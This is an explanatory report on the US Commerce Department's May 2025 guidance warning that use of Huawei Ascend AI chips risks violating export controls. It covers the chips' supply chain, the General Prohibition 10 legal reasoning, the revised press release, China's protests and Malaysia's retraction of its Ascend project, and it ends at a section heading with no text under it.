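# The US guidance on using Huawei Ascend chips, and China's response

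## Huawei's Ascend chips and the US rules that apply to them

On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, warned companies inside and outside the United States that using certain Chinese AI chips risked violating US law. It named only chips from Huawei's Ascend line. In its first press release, BIS went further and described use of the chips anywhere in the world as a violation, but it soon replaced that sentence. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) condemned the guidance, said that it undermined the trade talks in Geneva, and threatened legal action against anyone who helped to carry it out.

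US export controls usually cover American goods leaving the United States. Ascend chips are Chinese, and someone who buys one in a third country may never deal with an American firm. The US claims authority over the chips because they were probably made with American software and machinery, and because it claims that someone broke US rules in the process.

### The chips

Ascend chips are accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs them. Companies use them to train and run AI models, as they do with chips from the American company Nvidia.

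The oldest version, the 910A, has 32 cores and can do up to 256 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work, according to *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on making the chip's arithmetic more precise. Its successor, the 910B, has 24 cores but a higher peak speed, which *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) puts at 376 trillion. *SGEMM-cube* lists peak speeds of 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100 and 989 trillion for the later H100.

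The 910C gets its extra speed mainly from packaging two dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) in one unit. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which calls the chip the Ascend 910, describes two identical dies with 24 matrix cores each, sharing eight stacks of memory. By core count, a 910C is roughly equivalent to two 910Bs. Huawei installs the chips in large systems. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes one with 48 servers, each holding eight 910Cs, for a total of 384 chips. There is much less to report about the 910D, the last of the three chips listed in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). BIS gave no specifications for any of the three, and it misspelled "Ascend" as "Ascent" in the 910D's name.

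### Who made the dies

Huawei designs chips but has depended on foundries, companies that manufacture other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest of them, made the original Ascend 910. US restrictions ended that business in September 2020, and TSMC has denied delivering anything to Huawei after that.

In autumn 2024, however, an examination of a newer Huawei product, the Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card, showed that its 910B chip came partly from Taiwan, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. The Canadian research firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, concluded that TSMC had manufactured the die. Earlier reports had named the Chinese foundry SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) as the manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC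 halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

The suspected route to Huawei ran through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that Sophgo had ordered a chip from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo said it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei, and Huawei said it had never brought the 910B to market. The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. TSMC's denial and the TechInsights finding can both be true, since TSMC could have shipped to an intermediary without recording any shipment to Huawei.

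The number of dies that took this route is less certain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that government officials had put it at more than two million 910B dies, all of which Huawei already had. *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes the passage. Reuters reported nearly three million chips of the matching design, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*. Neither figure comes from a published record. If two million is about right, and the dies suit the two-die package, they would make roughly a million 910Cs.

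In October 2025 TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies in multiple samples of the 910C too, along with components from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The Commerce Department was already investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) summarises an April 2025 Reuters report that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the matter, though it was unclear how and when the investigation would end.

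The public US case about SMIC is an inference. BIS did not mention SMIC or any other factory in the May guidance. It wrote that Chinese chips of this class were likely designed with US software or technology, made with equipment derived from US technology, or both. BIS (2025) had explained its reasoning in a January 2025 rule on foundries, where it stated that making advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools, and that exceeding its performance limits without them is "extremely challenging". This is plausible as a general statement about the industry, but it is weaker evidence than a dismantled chip because it does not identify the machines that made any particular Ascend die.

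### From American goods to foreign-made chips

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. An item is "subject to the EAR" when the United States claims export-control jurisdiction over it, wherever in the world it is. A transaction involving such an item does not always need a licence. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

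The recipient matters partly because of the Entity List, a BIS list of organisations to which listed exports need a licence. According to BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), an organisation can be added if there is reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. BIS added Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates in May 2019, and 46 more affiliates that August. It cited a federal indictment accusing Huawei of, among other things, conspiring to provide prohibited financial services to Iran.

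The listing restricted exports to Huawei of items subject to the EAR, but a chip that a Taiwanese foundry made to a Huawei design was generally not such an item, even if the foundry used American machines. The U.S. Department of Commerce moved to close this gap in May 2020. In its announcement, *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the department complained that Huawei was commissioning its chips from overseas foundries that used US equipment.

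The United States used the foreign direct product rule to close this gap. Under this rule, certain foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR because they are the direct product of particular US technology or software, or of a factory or equipment that is itself such a product. The May 2020 version covered semiconductor designs that Huawei and its listed affiliates produced with US software. It also covered chips that foreign foundries made from those designs on US-derived equipment, if the foundry knew the chips were destined for Huawei or a listed affiliate. Foundries had 120 days to deliver chips they had already started making, so the cut-off fell in September.

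In August 2020 BIS widened the rule again so that it no longer depended on who had designed the foreign-made item. For the rule to apply, it was enough to know that the item would go into something Huawei produced, bought or ordered, or that Huawei was a party to the transaction. BIS also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates, many of them cloud-computing businesses in countries such as Brazil, Singapore and Thailand.

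Dies made in Taiwan could violate US law because TSMC's equipment contains US technology, which brings its output within reach of the EAR. The Huawei-specific rule depends on what the parties know about where a chip is going, so an intermediary is useful because a foundry that believes its customer is Sophgo may not know that the chip is going to Huawei. In its January 2025 rule, BIS said in general terms that Chinese companies had made persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It also said that designers could misstate a chip's performance, and that a customer could order a modest die from the foundry and have another company package it into a product above the limit.

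### 3A090 and the performance threshold

Since October 2022, BIS has also controlled advanced chips based on their performance, whoever the buyer is. Under the 2022 rule, a chip above the limits in entry 3A090 of the US control list needs a licence to go to China if it is the direct product of US technology, even when nobody knows of a connection with Huawei. A TSMC die with the performance of a 910B would therefore have needed a licence to go to a Chinese customer such as Sophgo after that date.

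The main measure in 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. One of these multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and manufacturers conventionally count it as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. In practice one can take the speed on the data sheet and multiply it by the number of bits.

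The 910B performs 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 376 × 16 = 6,016, about a quarter above the threshold of 4,800. A version running at 320 trillion would still score 5,120. The 910C exceeds the threshold by more. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* gives the speed of the 384-chip system only as hundreds of petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), but even 200 petaflops would mean about 521 trillion per chip and a TPP of more than 8,300. Doubling the 910B's TPP would put the 910C at about 12,000.

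The 910A has a TPP of 4,096, which is below the 4,800 threshold, but 3A090 may still cover it. The entry also covers data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 if their "performance density" (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is high enough. Without the density test, a designer could avoid the controls by selling customers a larger number of small, efficient chips, each with a TPP just under 4,800.

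Later changes in US chip policy have left the 4,800 threshold in place. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but it did not amend the part of the regulations that contains 3A090. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no new threshold among the changes in the November 2026 rule.

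### The AI Diffusion Rule and the announcement of 13 May

BIS issued the Ascend warning alongside a larger decision about American chips. The Biden administration had published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. From 15 May, the rule would have required companies to get a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world.

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* shows that the burden would have varied a great deal by country. Companies headquartered in the United States or in one of a small group of close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could have received chips under an exception. Licence applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries would each have had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which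 BIS could double for governments that gave security assurances. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,824, so the basic allowance was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country. There were further exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators. The rule also required a licence for the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of the most powerful closed AI models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

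The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule two days before its compliance date. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Industry and US partners had made similar complaints, according to Morrison Foerster. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

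The announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, though. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to review the question. In May 2026, GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce completed a formal rulemaking, and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule only in November 2026.

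BIS issued three guidance documents with its announcement of 13 May 2025, including the warning about Ascend chips. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that suppliers may need a licence to provide advanced chips, or support, for training AI models on behalf of Chinese companies if they know that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The third document, summarised in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), lists warning signs and background checks to help companies recognise buyers who may divert advanced chips to prohibited users.

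## How the guidance turns use of a chip into a possible violation

BIS's three-page guidance warns people against using Ascend chips by applying an existing regulation, General Prohibition 10. The regulation works somewhat like a law against handling stolen goods. A person who had no part in the original offence can still break the law by buying or using the item if they know about the offence.

General Prohibition 10 is one of ten in BIS's *Part 736*, the part of the EAR that sets out what people may not do without permission. It covers buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, using and servicing an item, among other things. It applies if the item is subject to the EAR and the person knows that an export violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Most export rules concern whoever ships the goods, but this one also covers someone who uses an item without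 moving it.

BIS's *Part 764*, on enforcement, repeats the ban almost word for word and makes clear that it applies to people outside the United States. Congress put the same ban in the export-control statute (*50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*), with an exception for people who obtain authorisation.

### From the design files to the finished chip

Someone who buys an Ascend server has usually not violated the EAR before it arrives, so BIS had to identify an earlier violation in the chip's production. BIS first concluded that any 3A090 chip from a Chinese designer is likely subject to the EAR, wherever it is made, because its production probably involved American software or equipment.

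A designer has to send its design files to the foundry, which then has to send the finished chips back to the designer or on to a seller. BIS saw a "high probability" that both transfers required a licence, even if they took place entirely within China. It added that under the Huawei-specific foreign direct product rule, Huawei's part in a transaction can itself create a licence requirement.

If BIS never granted those licences, the design or production of the chip likely involved at least one violation. General Prohibition 10 would then apply to anyone who deals with the chip and knows this.

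The steps are not equally certain. BIS issues the licences, so it knows whether it granted any, but it did not disclose this in the guidance. The case for US jurisdiction is stronger for dies made by TSMC than for dies made in China, and a buyer who receives a 910C will rarely know which kind it contains.

### How publication supplies knowledge

Before May 2025, a company that had bought Ascend servers could have said it did not know how Huawei obtained its dies. The guidance makes this defence much harder because of how the EAR defines knowledge. Since 1996 the definition has included "an awareness of a high probability" that something is the case, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog. This wording is meant to cover people who deliberately avoid finding out. American anti-bribery law has used the same test since 1988 for companies that pay bribes through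 agents.

When BIS described the missing licences, it used the phrase "high probability", which comes from the definition of knowledge. Peter Lichtenbaum, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling and a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, concluded in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that BIS had effectively ensured that the knowledge requirement was met. On this reading, a company that deals in one of these chips may be liable if it cannot show that BIS authorised the chip's production.

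Another law firm, Freshfields, compares the guidance to an "is informed" letter addressed to a whole industry. BIS normally sends such letters to individual companies, telling them they need a licence for a particular product or customer. In 2025, for example, Nvidia reported that BIS had told it that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China.

Publishing the guidance gives people notice that a violation probably occurred, but it does not prove that one did. If a company contested a penalty, BIS would presumably still have to show that the chip was subject to the EAR and that someone had moved the chip or its design files without a required licence.

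### The aircraft list of 2022

BIS had used this technique before. According to Lichtenbaum, General Prohibition 10 had typically come up when companies reported their own mistakes. A company that discovered it had exported something illegally had to stop servicing the item until BIS gave permission.

That changed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. BIS began to require authorisation for aircraft subject to the EAR to go to Russia or Belarus, and on 18 March 2022 it started publishing a list of commercial and private aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia without it. The list eventually included hundreds of planes, and a maintenance company that worked on one of them could no longer say it had not known about the apparent violation. BIS warned that anyone, anywhere, who provided any form of service to the listed planes without authorisation risked violating the EAR, and it said this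 "effectively grounded" their international flights from Russia.

The chip guidance applies the same logic with weaker evidence. The aircraft list identified particular planes, and the suspected violation was a flight to a particular country. For the chips, BIS listed models and inferred the violation from how companies generally make such products, although two 910Cs in the same server could have different histories.

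### What users should check, and what they risk

The guidance lists three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and BIS presumes that General Prohibition 10 applies to them. BIS called the list illustrative and said it would update it as needed. The warning covers any 3A090 chip from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and it extends to boards and servers. The 910A is not on the list, possibly because TSMC made the original Ascend 910 openly until the 2020 cut-off.

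BIS told prospective users to check with their supplier before they do anything with such a chip. The supplier should confirm that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology from the designer to the factory and the transfer of the chip from the factory to the designer or other supplier. For an Ascend chip, the question ultimately goes to Huawei, which is unlikely to have papers showing either authorisation. BIS did not explain how a user might show instead that a chip was never subject to the EAR, for instance because a factory had made it without any American technology. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) concludes that companies can rebut the presumption in principle but will find it difficult in practice.

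None of the EAR's licence exceptions apply to General Prohibition 10. A company can ask BIS for permission under a procedure in Part 764 that also serves people who report their own violations. It has to describe the violation, including when and how it occurred, the quantity and value of the goods, and the identities of everyone involved. This suits an exporter that has found a mistake in its own records, but a foreign buyer of Ascend servers would have to describe a violation that it knows about only from the guidance.

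BIS made one exemption, promising not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis or evaluation, such as destructive testing, to determine what an individual chip can do. This protects companies like TechInsights, but probably not a cloud company that rents a whole cluster for a few months to see whether its customers like it.

A court can punish a wilful violation with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose civil fines itself, and it can deny a company export privileges, which may cut the company off from anything subject to the EAR. The threat of losing those privileges matters most to a data-centre operator outside the United States, which may never be tried in a US court but probably wants to keep buying Nvidia chips. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting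 against US interests, even if the company has broken no US law.

### Guidance compared with a regulation

Crowell & Moring wrote that the guidance "amounts to prohibitions" on the three chips, and Freshfields wrote that it effectively requires a licence for any use of them. This is sensible advice to clients, but guidance does not have the legal force of a regulation, so BIS could not charge anyone with disobeying it. BIS would have to charge a violation of General Prohibition 10 or the matching provision in the enforcement rules, and neither contains a presumption about Chinese chips. BIS stated in older guidance on the knowledge standard that the text "does not change or interpret the EAR", but it included no such statement in the Ascend guidance.

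When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, companies became unsure whether they still needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered firms outside China. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that the older licence requirements still applied, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the requirement to a regulation that took effect in November 2023. This was a more ordinary use of guidance, because BIS was restating a published requirement. In the Ascend guidance, BIS also made a factual claim about what had probably happened in Huawei's supply chain, and the legal conclusion depends on that claim.

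An agency document can count as a rule even if it isn't labeled as one. GAO treated BIS's policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule as a rule, even though BIS had announced it in a press release. Someone could try to argue that a presumption is also a rule if companies treat it as binding.

### A data centre and its suppliers

Suppose a company in Thailand buys one of Huawei's systems with 384 Ascend 910Cs and rents out computing time on it. If BIS's reasoning is correct, the company has ordered, bought, stored and used items connected with a violation, and a bank that lent it the money has financed them. The rules apply to both even though neither is American. If the company bought the system before the guidance came out on 13 May 2025, that would help it defend only the purchase. It is still using the chips after that date, and BIS made no exception for systems already in operation.

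General Prohibition 10 forbids use as well as export, and the company is plainly using the chips to run its business, so it would have a weak defence if it argued that renting out computing time is not an export. BIS did take the position in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The position of the company's customers is less certain, because someone who trains a model on a rented 910C is using it in the everyday sense, but BIS did not discuss remote customers in the guidance.

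The guidance could reach firms that never handle an Ascend chip. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials, in talks with industry groups after the guidance came out, said most activities connected to one of these chips would raise an issue under General Prohibition 10. They said that exporting any item, such as a power supply, that a third party will build into a server with such a chip would expose the exporter to enforcement. Updating software that runs on those servers would count as servicing the chip if the software supports the chip's use.

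Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis for this position unclear. General Prohibition 10 forbids dealings with the item connected to the violation, here the chip. A firm that sells a power supply to a server manufacturer is arguably neither using nor servicing the chip. He suggested that BIS put its interpretation in an official document and explain its legal reasoning.

His objection is stronger for parts than for software. Updating the driver that lets programs run on an Ascend chip is close to what most people would call servicing the chip, while a power supply would work just as well with any other processor. BIS could respond that General Prohibition 10 covers servicing an item "in whole or in part" and that the guidance extends to servers. Replacing a power supply looks more like servicing if the item is the whole server, but BIS would then have to show that the server is itself subject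 to the EAR and connected with a violation.

An older rule on Libya bears on this question but does not settle it. When the United States lifted its embargo on Libya in 2004, General Prohibition 10 still barred people from repairing equipment that had been sent there illegally. BIS wrote a special section, now in Part 764, to address this. The section also applies if an exporter knows that an item going to a third party "will be used on" certain equipment of this kind. Lichtenbaum's side could argue that BIS had to add these words because the general ban did not cover suppliers. BIS could answer that the section explains how the general ban applies, and therefore shows that the agency has long read the ban to cover suppliers. I find the first argument a little better because the section says it "also applies" to such exports.

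BIS might also be able to pursue suppliers under a separate provision that forbids aiding or abetting someone else's violation. If the Thai company breaks the law by using its servers, a firm that knowingly keeps them running may be aiding that violation. According to Lichtenbaum, however, the officials relied on General Prohibition 10.

### Updates, enforcement and the November 2026 rule

In November 2025 the BIS guidance still listed only the original three chips, although Crowell & Moring had expected the agency to name more. It is unclear whether BIS has since added newer Ascend models, but a new chip that meets the 3A090 limits falls under the warning even if BIS doesn't list it. It is also unclear whether BIS has penalised anyone for using an Ascend chip. A lack of public cases would be weak evidence about the guidance's effect, because a company that reads it and buys Nvidia chips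 instead commits no violation for BIS to penalise.

On 19 November 2026 an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has collected public comments, changed some of the regulations behind the guidance. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS's summary of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not mention withdrawing the Ascend guidance. The rule amends ten parts of the EAR, but not the parts containing General Prohibition 10 and the penalties.

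The rule does change a provision that BIS cited in the guidance as a source of licence requirements for design files and chips. The new version replaces the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement with one for particular destinations, including China, so BIS can still argue that sending a 3A090 chip from a foreign foundry to a Chinese designer requires a licence. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. This could give BIS a more recent violation to cite, because shipping an Ascend server from China to the Thai company would now probably require its own licence if the server is subject to the EAR.

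Whether the server is subject to the EAR depends partly on the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which BIS also cited. That rule has a product test, which concerns what an item is and how it was made, and a destination test, which concerns where it is going. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule keeps the worldwide destination scope. A narrower scope might have made it harder for BIS to claim authority over a Chinese chip on its way to a non-Chinese company in a third country. It would have affected Huawei's chips less than those of other Chinese designers, because the Huawei-specific rule offers a separate basis for jurisdiction.

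Foundries and packaging companies already had to presume that certain advanced chips were 3A090 data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is from a country subject to a licence requirement. This should make it harder for an intermediary to order dies as Sophgo allegedly did, and easier for BIS to identify a violation if a foundry ships them anyway.

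The rule also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster notes that the control covers 3A090 items generally and also applies when a data centre changes its use after the original export. The wording appears broad enough to include Ascend chips that are subject to the EAR, although BIS presented the control as a way to protect American technology. The threshold is equivalent to about 1,000 910C chips, at roughly 12,000 TPP each. The Thai company's single system would fall well below it, but three such systems rented entirely to Chinese customers would exceed it.

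## The changed press release and the US–China trade talks

BIS wrote its guidance in terms of probability and risk, but in its first press release, dated 12 May 2025, it stated without qualification that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. By 16 May BIS had replaced this with a milder sentence. The United States and China had agreed to a truce in their trade war that same week, and Chinese officials soon said the guidance breached it.

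### Two versions of one sentence

| | First press release | Revised press release | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 May | 13 May | 13 May |
| Chips | Huawei Ascend chips | Chinese advanced chips, "including specific Huawei Ascend chips" | Chinese 3A090 chips, with the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples |
| Effect of using them | Violates US export controls | Carries "risks" | "Risks violating" US export controls |
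| Place | "Anywhere in the world" | None given | "In the United States and abroad" |

BIS no longer said flatly that using the chips was illegal, but it widened the sentence from Huawei's chips to advanced Chinese chips in general. It kept the next item in the list, a warning about the "potential consequences" of letting American chips be used to train and run Chinese AI models.

BIS changed the wording within about three days. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) carried the first version on the afternoon of 13 May, Washington time. On 16 May Akin Gump added a note to its summary of the announcement, saying that BIS had published an updated release. BIS dated the revised release 13 May and did not mark it as a correction, so its date does not show when the wording changed. A Chinese state television reporter still used the first wording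 in a question on 15 May, and a *Global Times* reporter asked about "risks" on 16 May, but the first may have relied on older news and the second may have read the guidance itself.

BIS does not seem to have changed the guidance. Akin Gump's summary, dated 13 May, already described the document as alerting industry to risks. On 15 May, the Associated Press quoted the document's phrase "risks violating U.S. export controls", which is still there today, in a story Broadband Breakfast published as *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend Advanced Computer* (2025). The new press release therefore did not improve the legal position of data-centre operators outside the United States.

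### What the two sides promised in Geneva

US and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side. The United States had raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to as much as 145 per cent, and China had retaliated.

The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) sets out the commitments, most of which concern tariffs. Each side agreed to suspend 24 percentage points of a 34-point tariff for 90 days, keep the other 10, and remove the increases it had made in the second week of April. The total US tariff fell to 30 per cent rather than 10, because a separate 20 per cent tariff over the fentanyl trade stayed in place. The two governments also agreed to set up a mechanism for further talks.

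China promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The United States made no promise about measures other than tariffs, and the statement does not mention export controls, chips or Huawei.

### China's protests

China did not at first connect the guidance with the Geneva talks. On 15 May, MOFCOM spokesperson He Yongqian called the US announcement "non-market, unilateral coercion" and urged the United States to correct it immediately (MOFCOM, 2025). Earlier in the same press conference, she had described the Geneva talks as constructive, and she did not accuse the United States of breaking what it had agreed there.

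The foreign ministry addressed the subject the next day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 16, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Lin objected to "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for the application of US law abroad, and said that China "absolutely does not accept it". He did not mention Geneva in his answer either.

On 19 May, MOFCOM said it had protested at all levels through the new consultation mechanism and had told the US side that the guidance seriously undermined the Geneva consensus. According to CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance*, the ministry acknowledged that BIS had adjusted the wording of the press release but maintained that the guidance was as discriminatory as before. It also complained that the United States was trying to interfere with how Chinese companies use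 Chinese chips inside China. This was a fair reading, because BIS made no exception in the guidance for users in China. On 21 May, MOFCOM threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the US measures.

The US government had accused China of violating the Geneva consensus, and by 2 June MOFCOM had responded with a list of alleged American breaches. Xinhua's *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025) gives three: the AI chip guidance, a halt to sales of chip-design software to China, and the announcement that the United States would revoke Chinese students' visas.

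### Whether the guidance broke the Geneva agreement

The guidance did not break any commitment in the joint statement. The United States had agreed to change certain tariffs by 14 May and to keep talking, and a warning about Huawei's chips does not change either side's tariffs. China can point to the preamble, which refers to a spirit of "mutual opening, continued communication, cooperation, and mutual respect". Publishing a worldwide warning against China's leading AI chips the day after the statement was hardly in that spirit, but the preamble comes before the list of actions that the parties "commit to take" and adds no commitments of its own.

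MOFCOM may have meant more than the published text when it referred to a consensus. On 15 May its spokesperson said that the two sides had reached "a series of important consensus" in addition to the joint statement, which could include private understandings. If the American negotiators had said in Geneva that they would hold off on new chip restrictions, for example, China would have good reason to feel cheated. But neither government has published such an assurance. On 2 June MOFCOM also accused the United States of violating the consensus from a phone call between the two presidents on 17 January, which is even harder to check.

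A broad reading of the agreement would also have caused problems for China. Greer told US media that China had agreed to lift its April restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Reuters asked MOFCOM about this on 15 May and the foreign ministry on 16 May, and neither answered directly. If those restrictions were countermeasures against the United States, the joint statement covered them. The American complaint about rare earths therefore had a firmer basis in the text than the Chinese complaint about the guidance.

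### Possible reasons for the change

The Commerce Department does not appear to have explained why it rewrote the press release. Spokespeople for the department and the White House did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked for comment, according to The Star's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips*.

Chinese pressure may have prompted the change. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2025), the department removed the reference to the whole world "during a spat with Beijing", and MOFCOM says it protested privately after the original announcement. The US administration had just negotiated a truce and had an obvious reason to avoid an early quarrel. However, the evidence for this explanation is mostly the timing. BIS may have changed the text before MOFCOM's first public response on 15 May, and it is unclear when the private protests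 began. In its statement of 19 May, MOFCOM did not claim that its protests had caused the change.

BIS may also have been correcting a mistake. The first release overstated the guidance because it did not allow for users who know of no violation, who have permission from BIS or who are only testing a chip. A lawyer comparing the release with the guidance would have quickly noticed the discrepancy, and a company accused of a violation could have cited it.

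The new wording supports this second explanation. In the revised release, BIS describes its guidance as "alerting industry to the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs", which is nearly identical to the guidance's opening sentence. The reference to "specific" Ascend chips also matches the guidance, which lists three models, and the new date is the one on the guidance. If BIS had only wanted to placate China, it would have had little reason to broaden the sentence to cover other Chinese companies' chips.

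These explanations are compatible, because a Chinese complaint could have prompted officials to reread the release and fix it by copying from the guidance. But if China did force the change, it gained very little.

### Malaysia's announcement and retreat

On 19 May, after BIS had softened the press release, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched an AI infrastructure project that looked like a test case for the guidance. The project was in Cyberjaya, a technology hub near Kuala Lumpur, and Huawei was a partner, along with the companies Skyvast and Leadyo. Teo called the launch "a national declaration", according to The Vibes' *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition* (2025).

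In her prepared remarks, Teo said that Malaysia would be the first country to activate Ascend-powered servers "at national scale", and that it would deploy 3,000 units by 2026. It is unclear whether a unit meant a chip or a server. If it meant a server, 3,000 units would contain 24,000 chips, at eight chips per server. According to Developing Telecoms, Teo said that the initial system ran on only eight Ascend processors. It was to host a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

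David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X, "As I've been warning, the full Chinese stack is here," meaning that Chinese companies were now supplying both the chips and the models. He added that the administration was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule "just in time". He argued that countries that could not easily buy American chips would turn to Huawei.

Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei on 20 May without giving a reason. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. Its statement is hard to reconcile with the eight processors, unless Huawei had lent them or someone else had supplied them. Whether the chips were sold or lent would matter little under General Prohibition 10, which covers both.

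On 21 May Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, distanced the government further from the project, describing it in *AI-Powered Government Infrastructure Must Go Through Appropriate Due Diligence* (2025) as a private initiative that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated. The ministry said that Malaysia was committed to complying with applicable export control laws and "emerging guidance from global regulatory authorities". That phrase fits the BIS guidance well, although the ministry did not name it. The ministry also reaffirmed Malaysia's sovereign right to make its own policies.

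The guidance probably made the project riskier for everyone involved, but its effect on the retraction cannot be separated from that of the other pressures. The Malaysian government had other reasons to avoid a dispute. US officials were already pressing it to stop the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and the country's data centres wanted to keep buying those chips. The retraction also came right after a public comment from the White House.

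Malaysia did not ban the chips either. Bernama's *Huawei AI Chip Project A Private Sector Initiative, Not Govt Backed* reported that the trade ministry, in a written reply to parliament that July, said private companies' choice of AI technology is "not subject to government control". This left the decision, and the legal risk, with companies such as Skyvast.

### From London to the September investigation

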